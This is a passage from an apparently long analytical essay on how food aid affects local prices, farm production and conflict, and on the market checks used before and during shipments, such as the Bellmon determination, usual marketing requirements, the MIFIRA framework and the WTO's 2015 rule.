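When public pharmacies opened in Chile, private pharmacies raised their prices. They left the cheaper, lower-quality products to the public pharmacies and specialised in better ones. Food aid could in principle raise prices in the same way if better-off families avoid the kind of grain donated. A planner that has data only on how much food it is adding may then be wrong about the direction of the price change as well as its size.

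### Reports of steep falls

Mozambique is the best-documented harmful case. Donors supplied yellow maize, while Mozambican farmers and traders also dealt in white maize. Tschirley, Donovan and Weber (1996) found the yellow maize selling below import parity. According to Arega and Shively's summary, this discouraged both farmers and traders and undermined investment in growing and marketing white maize.

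The link to aid is fairly direct in this case. A good harvest can also push prices below import parity, but here the cheap maize was the aid itself, and no merchant could import maize to compete with it without losing money. It is harder to say how much higher prices would have been without the aid. Arega and Shively note that the data came from a period when prices were already highly affected, which leaves little normal trade for comparison.

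Aid can also reach markets it was not meant to supply. In southern Somalia in 2000, sorghum prices fell after food aid sent to Ethiopia crossed the border. This fits the theory, since grain moves to whoever will pay for it. But the timing alone cannot establish how much of the fall was due to aid, because a good local harvest would also have lowered prices.

Malawi was forecast to be 600,000 tonnes short of food in 2002–03. Oxfam's *Food aid or hidden dumping?* (2005) blames donors for overreacting to that figure, causing a severe fall in cereal prices and hurting local producers. Oxfam was campaigning for stricter trade rules on food aid at the time, and the fall could have had other causes. The harvest might have been better than forecast, or private merchants might have seen the same forecast and imported maize. Either would have left Malawi with more food than donors had planned for,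 and the aid would then have added to an existing surplus. On this account, the donors' mistake was to treat an uncertain forecast as certain.

Oxfam also quotes a rice farmer in Central Java, who said in 2001 that his price had dropped by some 40 per cent in a year, from about 2,650 rupiah a kilogram to about 1,600. He blamed rice from a government safety-net programme and had heard people say that it came from the United States. But one farmer is in no position to know why the price fell. Barrett warns that many claims of harm from food aid rest on anecdotes like this, or on aid and hardship occurring in the same place.

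### What makes harm more likely

Barrett concluded in a 2006 review that food aid is most likely to do harm when it arrives at the wrong time, when it misses the people who most need it, or when the local market is poorly connected to other markets. Barrett also described the evidence as thin and often contradictory. Later research has added more support for some of these conditions than for others.

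Isolation is now the best-supported explanation for why prices fell more in some markets than in others. In Mexico and Ethiopia, researchers compared well-connected and poorly connected markets within each country's programme and found that prices fell more in the poorly connected ones. The statistical evidence from each country is modest, but the two studies agree despite using different foods and different measures of isolation.

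The evidence on timing is less clear. Arega and Shively tested whether aid affected Ethiopian prices differently in the harvest season and found no strong sign that it did. That may be because the safety net was already timed to avoid the worst months, so there were few badly timed deliveries to study. The risk of bad timing was easier to see after the tsunami of December 2004, when the United States pledged 30,000 tonnes of food although Indonesia and Sri Lanka both expected bumper rice harvests from February. Oxfam warned that food bought outside the region would arrive late and compete with local rice at harvest time.

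Food aid is often poorly targeted. Ferrière and Suwa-Eisenmann cite a 2005 estimate by Planel that only 22 per cent of Ethiopians who lacked secure access to food received any aid, and they describe local leaders who controlled the lists of recipients and probably favoured their political allies. Food that goes to better-connected families is more likely to replace food they would have bought. Evaluations of the later safety net found that it was well targeted, which may partly explain why its effects on prices were so small.

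Monetised food aid is sold on the open market, with no targeting at all. Hoddinott and colleagues cite Barrett and Maxwell's earlier finding that monetisation lowers food prices in recipient countries. In Mozambique, too, the reported damage came from aid maize sold at a low price. The modern studies that found small effects all examined food that governments gave to chosen households or sold to them cheaply as a fixed ration, so they are not evidence that selling a shipload of wheat on the open market would also have small effects.

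Donors have shifted away from such sales. Programme aid, nearly all of which was sold on the market, fell from 58 per cent of cereal food aid in 1988–91 to 19 per cent in 2000–03, while emergency aid rose from 18 to 57 per cent, according to Oxfam. The older reports of harm and the newer measurements probably differ partly because donors improved how they gave food.

### How a small average can hide a steep fall

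Suppose an agency sends food to 200 markets. In 190 of them, traders adjust and the price does not change. The other ten are cut off, and the price there falls by 30 per cent. The average fall across all 200 is 1.5 per cent, which a study as precise as the Mexican one, with its standard error of 2 percentage points, could not distinguish from zero. Such a study could correctly report no significant effect even though farmers in ten markets lost 30 per cent of the value of their crop.

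The effect also need not grow in proportion to the delivery, because aid starts to lower the price only once it has replaced all of a district's imports. As this reasoning predicts, Tadesse and Shively found that Ethiopian prices fell only above a certain level of aid. A modest programme may therefore run for years without harm and then, when it expands, cause a sharp fall that could not have been predicted from its earlier price records.

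The way researchers find their cases widens the contrast. Experiments and good household surveys tend to come from orderly programmes, with regular deliveries and lists of recipients. Failures become famous because prices collapsed, and they often happen in emergencies, when records are poor. The experiments and surveys therefore probably understate the harm that a badly run shipment can do, and the famous failures probably overstate how often that harm happens.

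An AI planner would need prices from individual markets, above all the isolated ones, because the average price across all the districts it supplies would be a poor measure of its side effects. Prices from isolated markets are the hardest to get. Ethiopia's statistical agency collects its monthly prices in large urban markets, so Hoddinott and colleagues had to rely on what people in the smaller rural markets remembered.

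## Whether farmers grew less

Economists can't tell from a lower price alone how much farmers will grow, so they had to study harvests separately. Some early studies found that food aid reduced harvests. Most later ones found little or no loss, partly because researchers took more account of the fact that aid often goes to places where farming is already doing badly.

### The Indian debate

Most of the early evidence that food aid reduced production comes from India, which received enormous amounts of American grain under Public Law 480. According to Awokuse, Mann concluded in 1967 that the imports had significantly reduced Indian farm output. Seevers (1968), in *An Evaluation of the Disincentive Effect Caused by P. L. 480 Shipments*, estimated that 20 per cent more grain between 1956–57 and 1961–62 would have lowered Indian grain prices by 1.6 per cent and grain output by 0.4 per cent. Seevers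 thought modest population growth could offset effects of this size in many cases.

The 0.4 per cent is a share of the whole Indian harvest, while the 20 per cent is a share of the much smaller shipments, so the drop in production is larger relative to the extra aid than it looks. If shipments equalled 5 per cent of the harvest, for example, 20 per cent more aid would add grain equal to 1 per cent of the harvest, and farmers would grow 0.4 per cent less. The smaller harvest would offset 40 per cent of the extra aid.

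*Implications of Food Aid for Price Policy in Recipient Countries*, by von Braun and Huddleston, cites a later and more detailed study by von Plocki in 1979. He estimated that India grew 15 tons less grain for every additional 100 tons of aid, which left the country with 85 more tons to eat. That loss is smaller than the 22.5 tonnes per 100 in the earlier example of a closed district, and is about what Schultz's theory would predict for a country where some of the aid went to people who could not otherwise have bought grain.

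Isenman and Singer objected in 1977 that the models in the early studies followed only the first fall in price and missed the later recovery. Aid can increase employment and output elsewhere in the economy, and workers with new wages buy more grain in later years, which supports the price that farmers receive. Isenman and Singer also found that the disincentive effect had weakened considerably as the Indian government improved food distribution.

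The effect on farmers depends partly on how the grain is distributed. India's government sold the wheat through ration shops at a low fixed price instead of simply releasing it onto the open market. Farmers lose few sales this way if the ration shops' customers are poor. A government can also use the proceeds to buy local grain at a guaranteed price. Von Braun and Huddleston blame the neglect of such two-part markets for much of the exaggeration in early work. They cite a study of Brazil, where the government used its revenue from imported wheat to support the price paid to wheat farmers, who then grew more.

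Blandford and von Plocki also showed that estimates of how Indian farmers responded to prices were unstable and could even change sign. This weakens the early findings of harm, but it should also lower confidence in the reassuring estimates, since they depend on the same kind of number.

Maxwell and Singer reviewed 21 studies of food aid in 1979. Only six reported a significant disincentive, and four of those were about India. The general case against food aid thus relied heavily on evidence from one country, whose government had since changed its policy.

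### Counting the wrong crop

A study can also find a loss where farmers have merely changed crops. Von Braun estimated in 1982 that wheat aid reduced Egypt's wheat harvest by 4 to 9 per cent of the amount of aid. Most of the reduction came from farmers moving land to other crops, so Egypt's total farm output fell by less than its wheat output.

Taiwan received large amounts of American wheat in the 1950s and 1960s. Its own wheat harvest grew quickly in the first decade and fell back to its starting level in the second. Total farm output grew by 4.6 per cent a year in the first decade and 5.9 per cent in the second, which is exceptionally fast. Farmers had found winter crops that paid better than wheat, and because people could eat the donated wheat, the country exported more of its rice. Von Braun and Huddleston conclude that a single crop is not enough to judge the disincentive effect.

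They also point to 16 developing countries whose food production grew especially fast between 1961 and 1976, and which received about 80 per cent more food aid per person than the average recipient. This shows that a country can receive a lot of food aid and still have a thriving farm sector. It is not evidence that the aid helped, because the countries were chosen for their fast growth. Donors may have preferred governments that were already competent.

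### Falling harvests in Africa

By the 1980s attention had moved to Africa. Food production per person in sub-Saharan Africa fell steeply between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, while food aid to the region grew nearly fivefold. Some observers concluded that the aid had caused the decline.

In *Does food aid depress food production?*, Lavy (1990) tested whether food aid reduced African food production, using a vector autoregression, a statistical model that predicts each of several series from the past values of all of them. Lavy found that aid had a significant positive effect on production, large enough to outweigh any disincentive. The effect was more likely to be positive in countries that used a lot of fertiliser. Lavy suggests that a government with a regular supply of aid spends less on importing food and can invest the savings in farming, particularly if donors insist on it. An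 older worry was that free grain lets governments neglect their farmers, and which of the two happens presumably depends on the government.

*Does food aid really have disincentive effects?* (Abdulai, Barrett and Hoddinott, 2005) is the fullest attempt to separate the effects of food aid from those of the hardship that prompts it. It covers both households and countries. The household data came from a 1994–95 survey of rural Ethiopia. When the researchers simply compared families who received food aid with families who did not, the aid looked harmful. Families on aid worked less, invested less in their farms and took part less often in groups in which neighbours share farm labour. The differences were large and statistically significant.

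But aid officials do not choose families at random. Some free food goes to people too ill or frail to work. They would have worked less than their neighbours even without the food, so simply comparing the two groups makes it look as if the food caused the difference.

### How placement misleads

Economists call this a placement effect, and it can easily be larger than the effect a study is trying to measure. Suppose 20 districts each harvest 1,000 tonnes in a normal year, and a drought cuts the harvest in ten of them to 600 tonnes each. An agency sends food to eight of the dry districts and, through error or favouritism, to two of the others. The aid lets families afford more seed, which raises the harvest by 20 tonnes in each district that receives it.

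| | Districts with aid | Districts without aid |
|---|---|---|
| **Drought** | 8 districts, 620 tonnes each | 2 districts, 600 tonnes each |
| **Normal rain** | 2 districts, 1,020 tonnes each | 8 districts, 1,000 tonnes each |
| **Average harvest** | 700 tonnes | 920 tonnes |

Comparing dry districts with dry districts, and normal ones with normal ones, shows the true gain from food aid, which is 20 tonnes. Anyone who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that food aid is ruinous, because the districts with aid harvested 24 per cent less on average.

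This works only if researchers can measure whatever guided the agency. Suppose the drought was worse in some districts, and the agency sent aid to those. The dry districts that got aid would have harvested 580 tonnes without it, and aid raised that to 600. The dry districts that got none harvested 640. A researcher who knows only that all ten had a drought will find an apparent loss of 40 tonnes.

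A simple comparison will also overstate the benefits of aid if the aid goes to farmers who were doing better anyway. Ferrière and Suwa-Eisenmann cite evidence that Ethiopia's government favoured the Tigray region, with which it had close ties. Barrett describes research in rural Ethiopia in which richer households had workers to spare and took food-for-work jobs that poorer families could not manage.

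### What was left after the controls

The apparent harm to work and investment disappeared when Abdulai and colleagues adjusted for things that Ethiopian officials might have considered in distributing food: the age, sex and education of the head of the household, and the family's size, land and location. The true effect may still not have been zero, since officials may also have known things that the survey did not record. But if food aid had been making Ethiopian farmers idle on a large scale, these adjustments probably would not have removed all of the apparent harm.

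For the national question, the 2004 paper by Abdulai and colleagues used records from 42 African countries between 1970 and 2000. Written out for one country, their model is roughly

ΔP(t) = constant + Σ a_k ΔP(t−k) + Σ b_k ΔF(t−k) + cR(t) + dD(t) + error.

P is cereal production per person and F is food aid per person. Δ means the change from the previous year, and k is the number of years back, up to four. R is how far rainfall was from the country's average, and D is 1 in a year with a natural disaster or war and 0 otherwise. The b terms measure how aid affects later harvests. Using yearly changes removes the effect of anything about a country that stays the same, such as its soil. A second equation swaps P and F to estimate how harvests affect later aid.

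Food aid and production seemed to affect each other. When production fell, more aid followed, which is the placement effect at the country level. When aid rose by a kilogram per person, production was higher for the next three years, lower in the fourth, and hardly different after that. From 1986 on, the fourth-year dip disappeared, which may reflect better early warning of famines and better targeting. Abdulai and colleagues infer that farmers did face lower prices, but that aid more than made up for this by helping them with cash and risk.

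The positive result needs some caution. A terrible harvest brings in aid, and the next harvest is usually better because the rains return. The model accounts for past harvests and rainfall, but if it doesn't fully capture this rebound, part of the recovery will look like a benefit of the aid. The tests of influence show only that past aid helps predict production, not that it affects production. The model also assumes that aid works the same way in all 42 countries, from Mauritius to Sudan.

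Food aid does not seem to have caused a large, general fall in African production, and it is unclear whether it caused a rise. Christopher Barrett co-wrote much of this research, so it helps that others have reached similar conclusions. Lavy had already done so, and in 2004 Lowder found no significant effect on farm production across recipient countries, whether the food went to chosen groups or to governments for general sale.

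Abdulai and colleagues present their 2005 paper mainly as a lesson in method. They accept that badly targeted aid may hurt farmers who receive none of it, though their national results suggest this is not a large problem in general. They leave open how food aid affects a government's own efforts in agriculture.

### Fewer wheat growers in Ethiopia

Studies that measure only how much each farmer harvests can miss a fall in the number of farmers growing a crop. In their study of Ethiopian villages, Ferrière and Suwa-Eisenmann looked separately at whether households grew wheat and how much they grew. The average quantity of wheat aid made a household 3 per cent less likely to grow wheat. Among households that grew it, aid did not affect the quantity.

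The researchers followed the same families over time, which let them control for lasting differences between families who get aid and families who don't. To separate the decision to plant wheat from the decision about how much to plant, they needed something that affects only the first. They chose the share of the planting season taken up by religious holidays. This choice is ingenious but debatable, because a farmer who loses days to holidays might plant a smaller field rather than none.

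If the estimate is right, it may help explain why some studies of national totals found losses while household studies did not. The effect is also small and limited to one crop. A family that gives up wheat may plant barley or beans instead, just as Egyptian and Taiwanese farmers turned to other crops. In that case, the country would have fewer wheat growers but produce almost as much food.

### When aid paid for work on the land

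The best-known successes are food-for-work schemes. One in Baringo, a dry district of central Kenya, offered work during the lean season. Barrett reports that participants used the relief to buy fertiliser and hire labour for their own fields. They ended up with more produce to sell and more savings.

In Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, labourers earned food for building structures that keep soil and water on farmland. Families there also put more of their own labour and money into their land, probably because improvements bring a better return on a field that is no longer washing away. In the Ethiopian lowlands, labourers earned food for building a road that made it easier to reach markets. Within three years, people nearby had set up water mills and fruit plantations and revived cotton spinning and weaving, according to research that Abdulai and colleagues cite.

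These are individual projects, and people tend to write up the ones that go well. Jackson and Eade's 1982 book for Oxfam describes food-for-work schemes in several countries that did take labour from farms. The good cases still suggest what to copy. In Baringo, the work came at a time of year when cash was scarce and a ration freed some of it, and in Tigray the work left behind something that made farming more productive. Cash wages might have achieved either result as well. The cases show that food aid can support production, but they don't show that food was the best way to do it.

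### Operation Flood

India's dairy programme, Operation Flood, which began in 1970, is the most ambitious attempt to use donated food to build up the industry it might have harmed. The European Community had a milk surplus and gave India skimmed milk powder and butter oil through the World Food Programme. India sold them and used the money to organise small producers into village cooperatives and to link 18 of the country's best milk-producing areas with Delhi, Mumbai, Calcutta and Madras.

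By the end of 1985 the programme, which also had a World Bank loan, had 43,000 cooperatives and 4.25 million producers, most of them poor. The dairies it set up helped raise India's own output of milk powder from 22,000 tons in 1970 to 140,000 in 1989. Average milk consumption in India rose from 107 grams per person a day in 1970 to 193 in 1994.

Awokuse notes that donated milk powder from Europe hurt local dairies in several other countries. India avoided this, probably in large part because it sold the powder at commercial prices. Cheap powder would have undercut fresh milk, but powder sold at the going rate gave dairies a reason to keep buying from villagers. The proceeds then went to the people whose market the imports might have damaged.

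How much Operation Flood contributed to the growth in India's milk production is uncertain. By one estimate it added 40 million tons of milk in 1995, but that assumes production would otherwise have kept growing at its pre-1971 rate. Incomes and cities were growing too, and Abdulai and colleagues agree with critics that the programme should not get all the credit. A study in Karnataka found that families in the programme's villages produced one and a half to two times as much milk as families in other villages. But the programme began in the places best suited to dairying, so this comparison could easily favour it. A critic who discounts the raw figures from drought-stricken Africa should discount these for the same reason.

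### Haiti's rice

Haiti grew most of its own rice in the early 1980s and now imports most of it, largely from the United States. Around 1998–2000 it also received nearly 17 kilograms of food aid per person a year, the second-highest figure among ten severely undernourished countries that Awokuse lists. People often cite Haiti's shift to imported rice as proof that food aid destroys farming, but several other things happened to Haitian rice farmers over the same decades, and each would have left somewhat different evidence.

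| Possible cause | How it would hurt rice farmers | What the records should show |
|---|---|---|
| Tariff cuts | Foreign rice becomes cheaper, which limits what local rice can sell for | A lower price across the country soon after each cut |
| Commercial imports | Merchants bring in rice for less than it costs to grow locally | Imports rising when foreign rice gets cheaper, even if the tariff is unchanged |
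| Land degradation | Soil washes off bare hillsides and chokes irrigation canals | Falling yields, even in years with good prices |
| Food aid | Free or cheap food takes away customers | Prices falling near deliveries and soon after them, possibly to below the cost of importing rice |

In 1995 Haiti cut its duty on rice from 35 per cent to 3 per cent, under pressure from the United States and the International Monetary Fund. If importers had been paying the duty in full and passed on the whole saving, the price of imported rice fell by 24 per cent, since 1.03 is 24 per cent less than 1.35. Smuggling and weak enforcement would make the real fall smaller. Even so, few of the price effects economists have measured for food aid are nearly as large. Bill Clinton, the US president at the time, told a Senate committee in 2010 that the policy had been a mistake.

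A lower tariff hurts farmers by letting in more imports, so treating tariff cuts and commercial imports as separate causes would count much of the same loss twice. Food aid overlaps with both. Once merchants could import American rice freely, donated rice would mostly have replaced commercial imports, so any damage it did was probably greater in remote valleys or while the tariff was still high.

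The national figures cannot show how much each of these causes contributed to the decline, because nobody can observe how much rice Haiti would have grown with the old tariff and no aid. The 17 kilograms also cover every kind of food, and donated wheat flour takes fewer customers from rice farmers than the same amount of rice does. Eyewitnesses can't help much either, since American rice looks the same on a market stall whether a merchant or a government paid for it.

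A researcher would need rice prices from individual Haitian markets, and the dates and sizes of nearby aid deliveries, to estimate how much of the loss aid caused. Without those data, it seems most likely that cheap commercial rice did more harm than donated rice, that erosion made it harder for farmers to compete, and that aid contributed an unknown amount. Aid might also have contributed in a way that price records would not show, if dependence on foreign donors made it harder for Haiti to refuse the tariff cut.

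### Does food aid cause civil war?

In 2014 Nunn and Qian reported that American food aid increased civil conflict in the countries that received it, a much graver side effect than a poor harvest. This is easy to believe, because armed groups steal food from convoys and tax the people who receive it. Oxfam America's *Does food aid cause conflict?* treats the study as a reminder that even simple kinds of aid can have complex effects.

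Donors send food to countries at war, so a correlation between aid and conflict would not show that aid causes conflict. Nunn and Qian therefore used the size of the American wheat harvest, which affects American aid but does not itself cause wars in Africa. Economists call such a variable an instrument. If conflict rises after good American harvests, mainly in countries that regularly receive American food, the aid would seem to be responsible.

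Christian and Barrett (2022), in *Spurious Regressions and Panel IV Estimation*, accept that American harvests do not depend on foreign wars. They object that the study's 36 years amount to fewer than 36 separate tests, because each year was much like the one before. The correlation between one year and the next was above 0.9 for wheat production and above 0.75 for conflict. Both rose and fell in long waves, and 36 years may contain only one or two waves of each, so the two series can easily line up by chance.

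A simplified version of their model shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose that food aid has no effect on war at all, and that donors send 2 extra kilograms per person for each extra point on some scale of conflict. Suppose also that the wheat harvest has no influence on aid but happens to rise during a violent era. Conflict then goes up by some amount, g, for each extra unit of wheat. Aid goes up by 2g, purely because donors are responding to the conflict. The instrumental method estimates the effect of aid by dividing the first number by the second:

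g / 2g = 0.5.

The estimate is half a point of conflict for every kilogram of food, when the true effect is zero. Wheat cancels out, leaving only the reciprocal of the donors' response to war. In reality, good American harvests do lead to more aid, which makes the error smaller. If each unit of wheat directly adds h kilograms of aid, the estimate becomes g / (2g + h), which is still above zero.

Nunn and Qian's method offers some protection against this because it compares regular recipients of American food with countries that seldom received it. A wave of violence that affected every country equally would not distort the comparison, but one that hit regular recipients hardest would. Christian and Barrett argue that researchers who use this method seldom check for that.

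Despite the criticism, food aid could still do harm in a war. *Food Aid and Violent Conflict*, a review of the research, found no earlier study with a convincing way of isolating the effect, whether the results were reassuring or alarming. A mistake in either direction could lead to deaths. An agency that wrongly believed the 2014 finding might withhold food from people in war zones, who are often the hungriest.

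An AI planner that learned about side effects from historical records would be especially exposed to this error. It could compare its shipments with thousands of other series, many of which drift slowly over decades, and some would match closely by accident. A persuasive mechanism would not rule out coincidence, because someone can usually think of one afterwards. The planner would do better to count the independent rises and falls in the record, and to treat 36 years with two waves as closer to two observations than to 36.

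## Market checks before and during food shipments

Donor governments have had rules against harming markets with food aid since the 1950s. The oldest rules mainly protect exporters, and American law required no specific check for harm to farmers in the receiving country until 1977. Donors have since added better checks, but they have applied them unevenly and rarely checked afterward whether a shipment did any damage.

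### Usual marketing requirements

In 1954 the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) adopted principles for disposing of surplus crops. Under them, food aid was supposed to increase how much people in the receiving country ate, without replacing normal commercial imports or discouraging local production. The Consultative Subcommittee on Surplus Disposal, a group of embassy officials in Washington, oversees the principles.

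The subcommittee's main tool is the usual marketing requirement, a promise by the receiving country to keep up its normal commercial imports of a food on top of the aid. FAO (2001) describes the procedure in a handbook for members. The donor sets the requirement for the next 12 months, normally at the country's average commercial imports over the past five years. It can lower the figure, even to zero, if the country cannot afford that much. Other exporters then have at least 14 days to object. The donor notifies the subcommittee at least three working days before signing the agreement, and members can question it at their next meeting.

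A country that normally buys 50,000 tonnes of wheat abroad and accepts 20,000 tonnes of aid must still buy its usual amount, so it brings in 70,000 tonnes in total. This ensures only additional supply, which can lower the price that local farmers get. It doesn't ensure additional consumption, although FAO regards it as a way to do so.

The principles are not binding, so the subcommittee can embarrass a donor but cannot block a shipment. Donors can also skip the consultation for emergencies, gifts through private charities and small shipments, which they report afterwards. A shipment of grain other than rice counts as small if the donor sends the country no more than 10,000 tonnes in a year. That amount is trivial in world trade but would feed the cut-off district in the earlier example for a year. FAO set these exemptions according to the risk to commercial trade, and it acknowledges in its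 handbook that the subcommittee tends to focus on exporters' interests.

Some donors used the requirement to win sales by reserving part of the recipient's commercial purchases for their own exporters. Other members objected, and the practice declined after 1972. The subcommittee has also become less active. It met quarterly in 2005, according to FAO's *Consultative Subcommittee on Surplus Disposal Fortieth Report to the CCP* (2005), but a 2018 FAO document records a decision that it should meet only when necessary.

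### The Bellmon determination

The U.S. Congress passed the Bellmon Amendment, named for Senator Henry Bellmon of Oklahoma, in 1977, after hearings about American food that had spoiled in Bangladesh for lack of storage. Before any food could be shipped under Public Law 480, the amendment required the secretary of agriculture to determine that the receiving country had adequate storage and that the food would not cause a "substantial disincentive" to local production.

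The quality of the supporting analyses varied, so the US Agency for International Development (USAID), then the government's aid agency, wrote instructions for its staff. USAID's *Background Paper and Guide to Addressing Bellmon Amendment Concerns* (1985) assigns the analysis to American officials in the receiving country. They collect five years of figures on harvests, imports, consumption and prices for the donated food and its local substitutes, which for wheat are maize, sorghum and rice.

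The officials then work out what share of the country's staple food comes from American aid. If the share is low, a brief discussion is enough. Above 2 per cent, they should check whether prices have fallen unusually after allowing for inflation. As the share approaches 10 per cent, they may need to examine the market thoroughly. In 1977–78, cereal aid from all donors made up 2 per cent or less of staple food in 58 of 99 developing countries and more than 10 per cent in only seven, so most programmes would have needed only a light check.

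Officials also consider whether the food will arrive when local supplies are low, whether it will reach poor people, and whether the government already keeps farm prices down. For storage, they check the port, the warehouses and the transport available when the food is expected to arrive.

The analysis goes to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), and the State Department, the Treasury and others can comment on it. The secretary of agriculture delegated the decision to the general sales manager of the USDA's Foreign Agricultural Service, who reports it to Congress. This official also had an interest in selling American crops.

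A negative determination stops the programme until somebody fixes the problem, so this is a much stronger check than the FAO procedure. However, the officials can approve a harmful programme if the receiving government agrees to measures that offset the harm, such as paying farmers more. Shipments go ahead anyway if the government has already signed a purchase authorisation. In an emergency, the full analysis can wait until after approval.

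A national share can also hide local harm. A country that eats a million tonnes of grain a year might receive 15,000 tonnes of aid, or 1.5 per cent, which is low enough to qualify for only a brief discussion. If 10,000 tonnes go to isolated districts that together eat 50,000, the aid there equals 20 per cent of consumption. With the same elasticities as in the earlier example, and if recipients eat 40 per cent of the aid on top of their usual food, the price in those districts would fall by about 15 per cent. USAID warned its staff that small programmes could sometimes cause harm, but left them to work out which ones.

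The agency also told staff that it expected to find substantial problems in only a few countries, and that most analyses needed just enough data to show that harm was unlikely. Research on food aid gives some support to that expectation. But an official who sets out to show that harm is unlikely will usually find some evidence for it.

### Independent studies for USAID

Charities that planned to sell American food often wrote the Bellmon analyses themselves. A favourable analysis allowed the sale, and the sale paid for the charity's projects. A charity that reported a serious risk to farmers would therefore have put its own funding at risk.

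Preparing a separate analysis for each programme was also a lot of work. In 2002, organisations working in West Africa agreed to share short country profiles on a website. Each profile would include five years of figures on production, consumption and imports, and information about ports and storage. According to *West Africa Bellmon Studies*, an organisation could use a profile as a starting point even in a country where it had no staff. The profiles reduced duplicated work, but national figures from past years couldn't show what would happen in a particular market after the next harvest.

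In 2008 USAID hired a private contractor, Fintrac, to do independent market studies in its 20 priority countries. *International Food Assistance* (2011), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes the method. Fintrac's analysts studied five years of trends in imports and harvests, visited the country, and interviewed importers, millers and charities. They then recommended which foods to sell and how much, generally no more than 10 per cent of the country's commercial imports of each food. They also estimated what an importer would pay for the same food, so that the charity selling it would not undercut the market.

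These studies removed the most obvious conflict of interest, because the contractor didn't need the sale to go through. They also covered more than monetised food. A 2013 study of Nepal, which USAID commissioned under the same scheme, reviewed local markets, food programmes, ports, transport and storage, and recommended how to design programmes.

But the studies covered little of the programme in its early years. By May 2011 Fintrac had finished 13, and they were available for only 11 of the 63 cases in which USAID had sold food since 2008. None contained price projections, and USAID had not yet updated any of them.

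That was a serious gap because sales took so long. One charity in Bangladesh proposed a sale in August 2008 at an estimated $1,300 a tonne and sold the food 17 months later for $800. A study that was accurate when the charity applied could have been badly out of date by the time the food reached the market.

### A decision tree for choosing the response

Under the Bellmon procedure, an agency starts with a proposed shipment and looks for reasons to stop it. An agency can instead start with hungry people and compare several ways to help them. Barrett, Lentz and Maxwell (2007), in *A Market Analysis and Decision Tree Tool for Response Analysis*, built a method for this around two questions, whether local markets are functioning well and whether there is enough food nearby to fill the gap. They and others later developed it into the Market Information and Food Insecurity Response Analysis framework,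 or MIFIRA.

The agency first asks whether local markets work well. If they do, it gives cash. If they don't, it asks whether there is enough food nearby, and if there is, it buys food there and hands it out. It ships food from overseas only if the answer to both questions is no. Answering the first question involves several smaller ones, such as whether hungry families can reach a market, how much more food they would buy if they had cash, and whether traders could supply it without raising their prices much. For the second, the agency also has to check whether its own purchases would push up prices where it buys.

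Suppose a failed harvest has left families in a district short of 300 tonnes of maize a month. Two-thirds of them live near a market town, and the agency considers giving these families enough cash to buy the 200 tonnes they lack. A household survey suggests they would spend 60 per cent of the money on maize, or 120 tonnes' worth, and the rest on other food and debts. Traders say they have the lorries and credit to bring in another 120 tonnes a month at close to the present price, so cash should work for these families. If the agency gave cash to the whole district, families would try to buy 180 tonnes, and the price would rise.

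The other third of the families live two days' walk from the market and need 100 tonnes of maize. A town in the next province sells 5,000 tonnes a month, so buying it there would add 2 per cent to demand. Even if that town were closed to outside trade, the price would rise by only about 2.5 per cent, using the earlier elasticities. The agency can therefore buy the maize there and truck it to the remote families instead of shipping it from overseas.

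If the drought had also cut that town's sales to 500 tonnes a month, the same purchase would be 20 per cent of sales and could raise the price there by about a quarter. An overseas shipment would then do less damage, if it arrived in time.

Agencies have used the framework in places such as Marsabit, a remote district of northern Kenya, where *Responding to food insecurity* (Mude, Ouma and Lentz, 2012) applied it using household data, market surveys and group interviews. *Cash, Food or Vouchers?* compares urban and rural areas of Kenya and concludes that cash or vouchers suited both, but that urban markets could better handle a large increase in spending. Households headed by women strongly preferred food in rural areas but cash or vouchers in urban ones.

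The results of market checks depend heavily on what traders say they could supply. *Market Dynamics*, a World Food Programme study of Kenya's arid lands, drew on interviews with 1,652 traders over about three weeks in 2012. Traders know their business better than visiting economists do, but they may overstate their capacity if they expect a cash programme to bring them customers.

### How agencies choose in practice

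*Response analysis and response choice in food security crises* (2013) draws on interviews with aid workers, mostly in East Africa. Most agencies had no written procedure for choosing between food and cash. Experienced staff decided through informal discussion, quick assessments and memory. Often they had partly made the choice before assessing anything, because an agency that distributes food tends to assess the need for food.

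Almost all agencies, and donors especially, required a market analysis before a cash programme. They did one much less often before handing out food, although many aid workers knew that food affects markets too. Agencies had to justify using cash because it was newer, but they could distribute food out of habit. An agency could therefore avoid a difficult question about markets by choosing food, which was more likely to hurt farmers.

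Agencies did not always agree, even after a careful market analysis. During the 2011 famine in Somalia, the armed group Al Shabaab kept most of the agencies that could run a large food operation out of the affected area. Several teams studied whether traders would bring in food to sell if people had cash. Agencies interpreted the results very differently, and the cash programmes went ahead partly because a few donors and agencies were willing to take the risk.

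### Watching prices during delivery

A market can change after the last study, so somebody has to keep recording prices. In 1985, USAID instructed staff to revise a Bellmon analysis if local prices dropped unexpectedly after a good harvest. But prices usually fall at harvest anyway, so records from the delivery area alone can mislead, and it helps to compare them with prices in similar markets without aid. If maize prices fall by 20 per cent where food is arriving and by 12 per cent in the comparison markets, the extra 8 percentage points are a reason to investigate.

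An agency that monitors prices can change its plans only for food it still controls. It can hold sacks in a warehouse until the lean season, send them to another district, or give some families cash instead. It can do much less about food already at sea, and food aid can take up to five months to arrive. Price monitoring therefore works best when the agency keeps some of its deliveries uncommitted.

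The Famine Early Warning Systems Network, which the US government set up in 1985, has tracked food prices, harvests and weather in many poor countries. Its analysts mainly look for rising prices because its purpose is to warn of hunger, but the same records can also show a price collapse. The network went offline in January 2025 when the government froze foreign aid, and resumed part of its work later that year. An interruption like this leaves a gap in the price records that officials need to compare one season with the next.

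WFP staff are meant to use the agency's market functionality index when they design a programme, and again during delivery to see whether a market is getting worse. The index is part of the procedure for cash-based aid, so here too cash gets closer scrutiny than food.

### The WTO's rule on foreseeable harm

The World Trade Organization's original farm agreement protected rival exporters by barring donors from tying food aid to commercial exports. At a meeting in Nairobi in December 2015, member governments added a rule that also protects farmers. They agreed not to give in-kind aid that would harm, or could reasonably be foreseen to harm, local or regional production of the same food or a substitute.

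They also restricted monetisation. A donor may sell food aid only to pay for transport and delivery, or to relieve food shortages in poor countries that depend on imports. Every sale must follow an analysis of the local or regional market, and an independent organisation must handle the sale.

As written, this rule is stricter than the Bellmon test, which allows any disincentive that is less than "substantial". It also covers farmers in neighbouring countries. Because the rule concerns harm that a donor could reasonably foresee, a donor should not be able to excuse itself by failing to check for harm.

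The rule is hard to enforce because donors don't need the WTO's permission before they ship food, and only governments can bring a complaint. A maize farmer in a remote valley must rely on their government, which may be reluctant to bring a case against a country that is feeding its people. A rival exporter has more reason to complain, but mainly about its own lost sales. The rule's main practical use may be to give officials inside a donor government an argument for doing a proper analysis.

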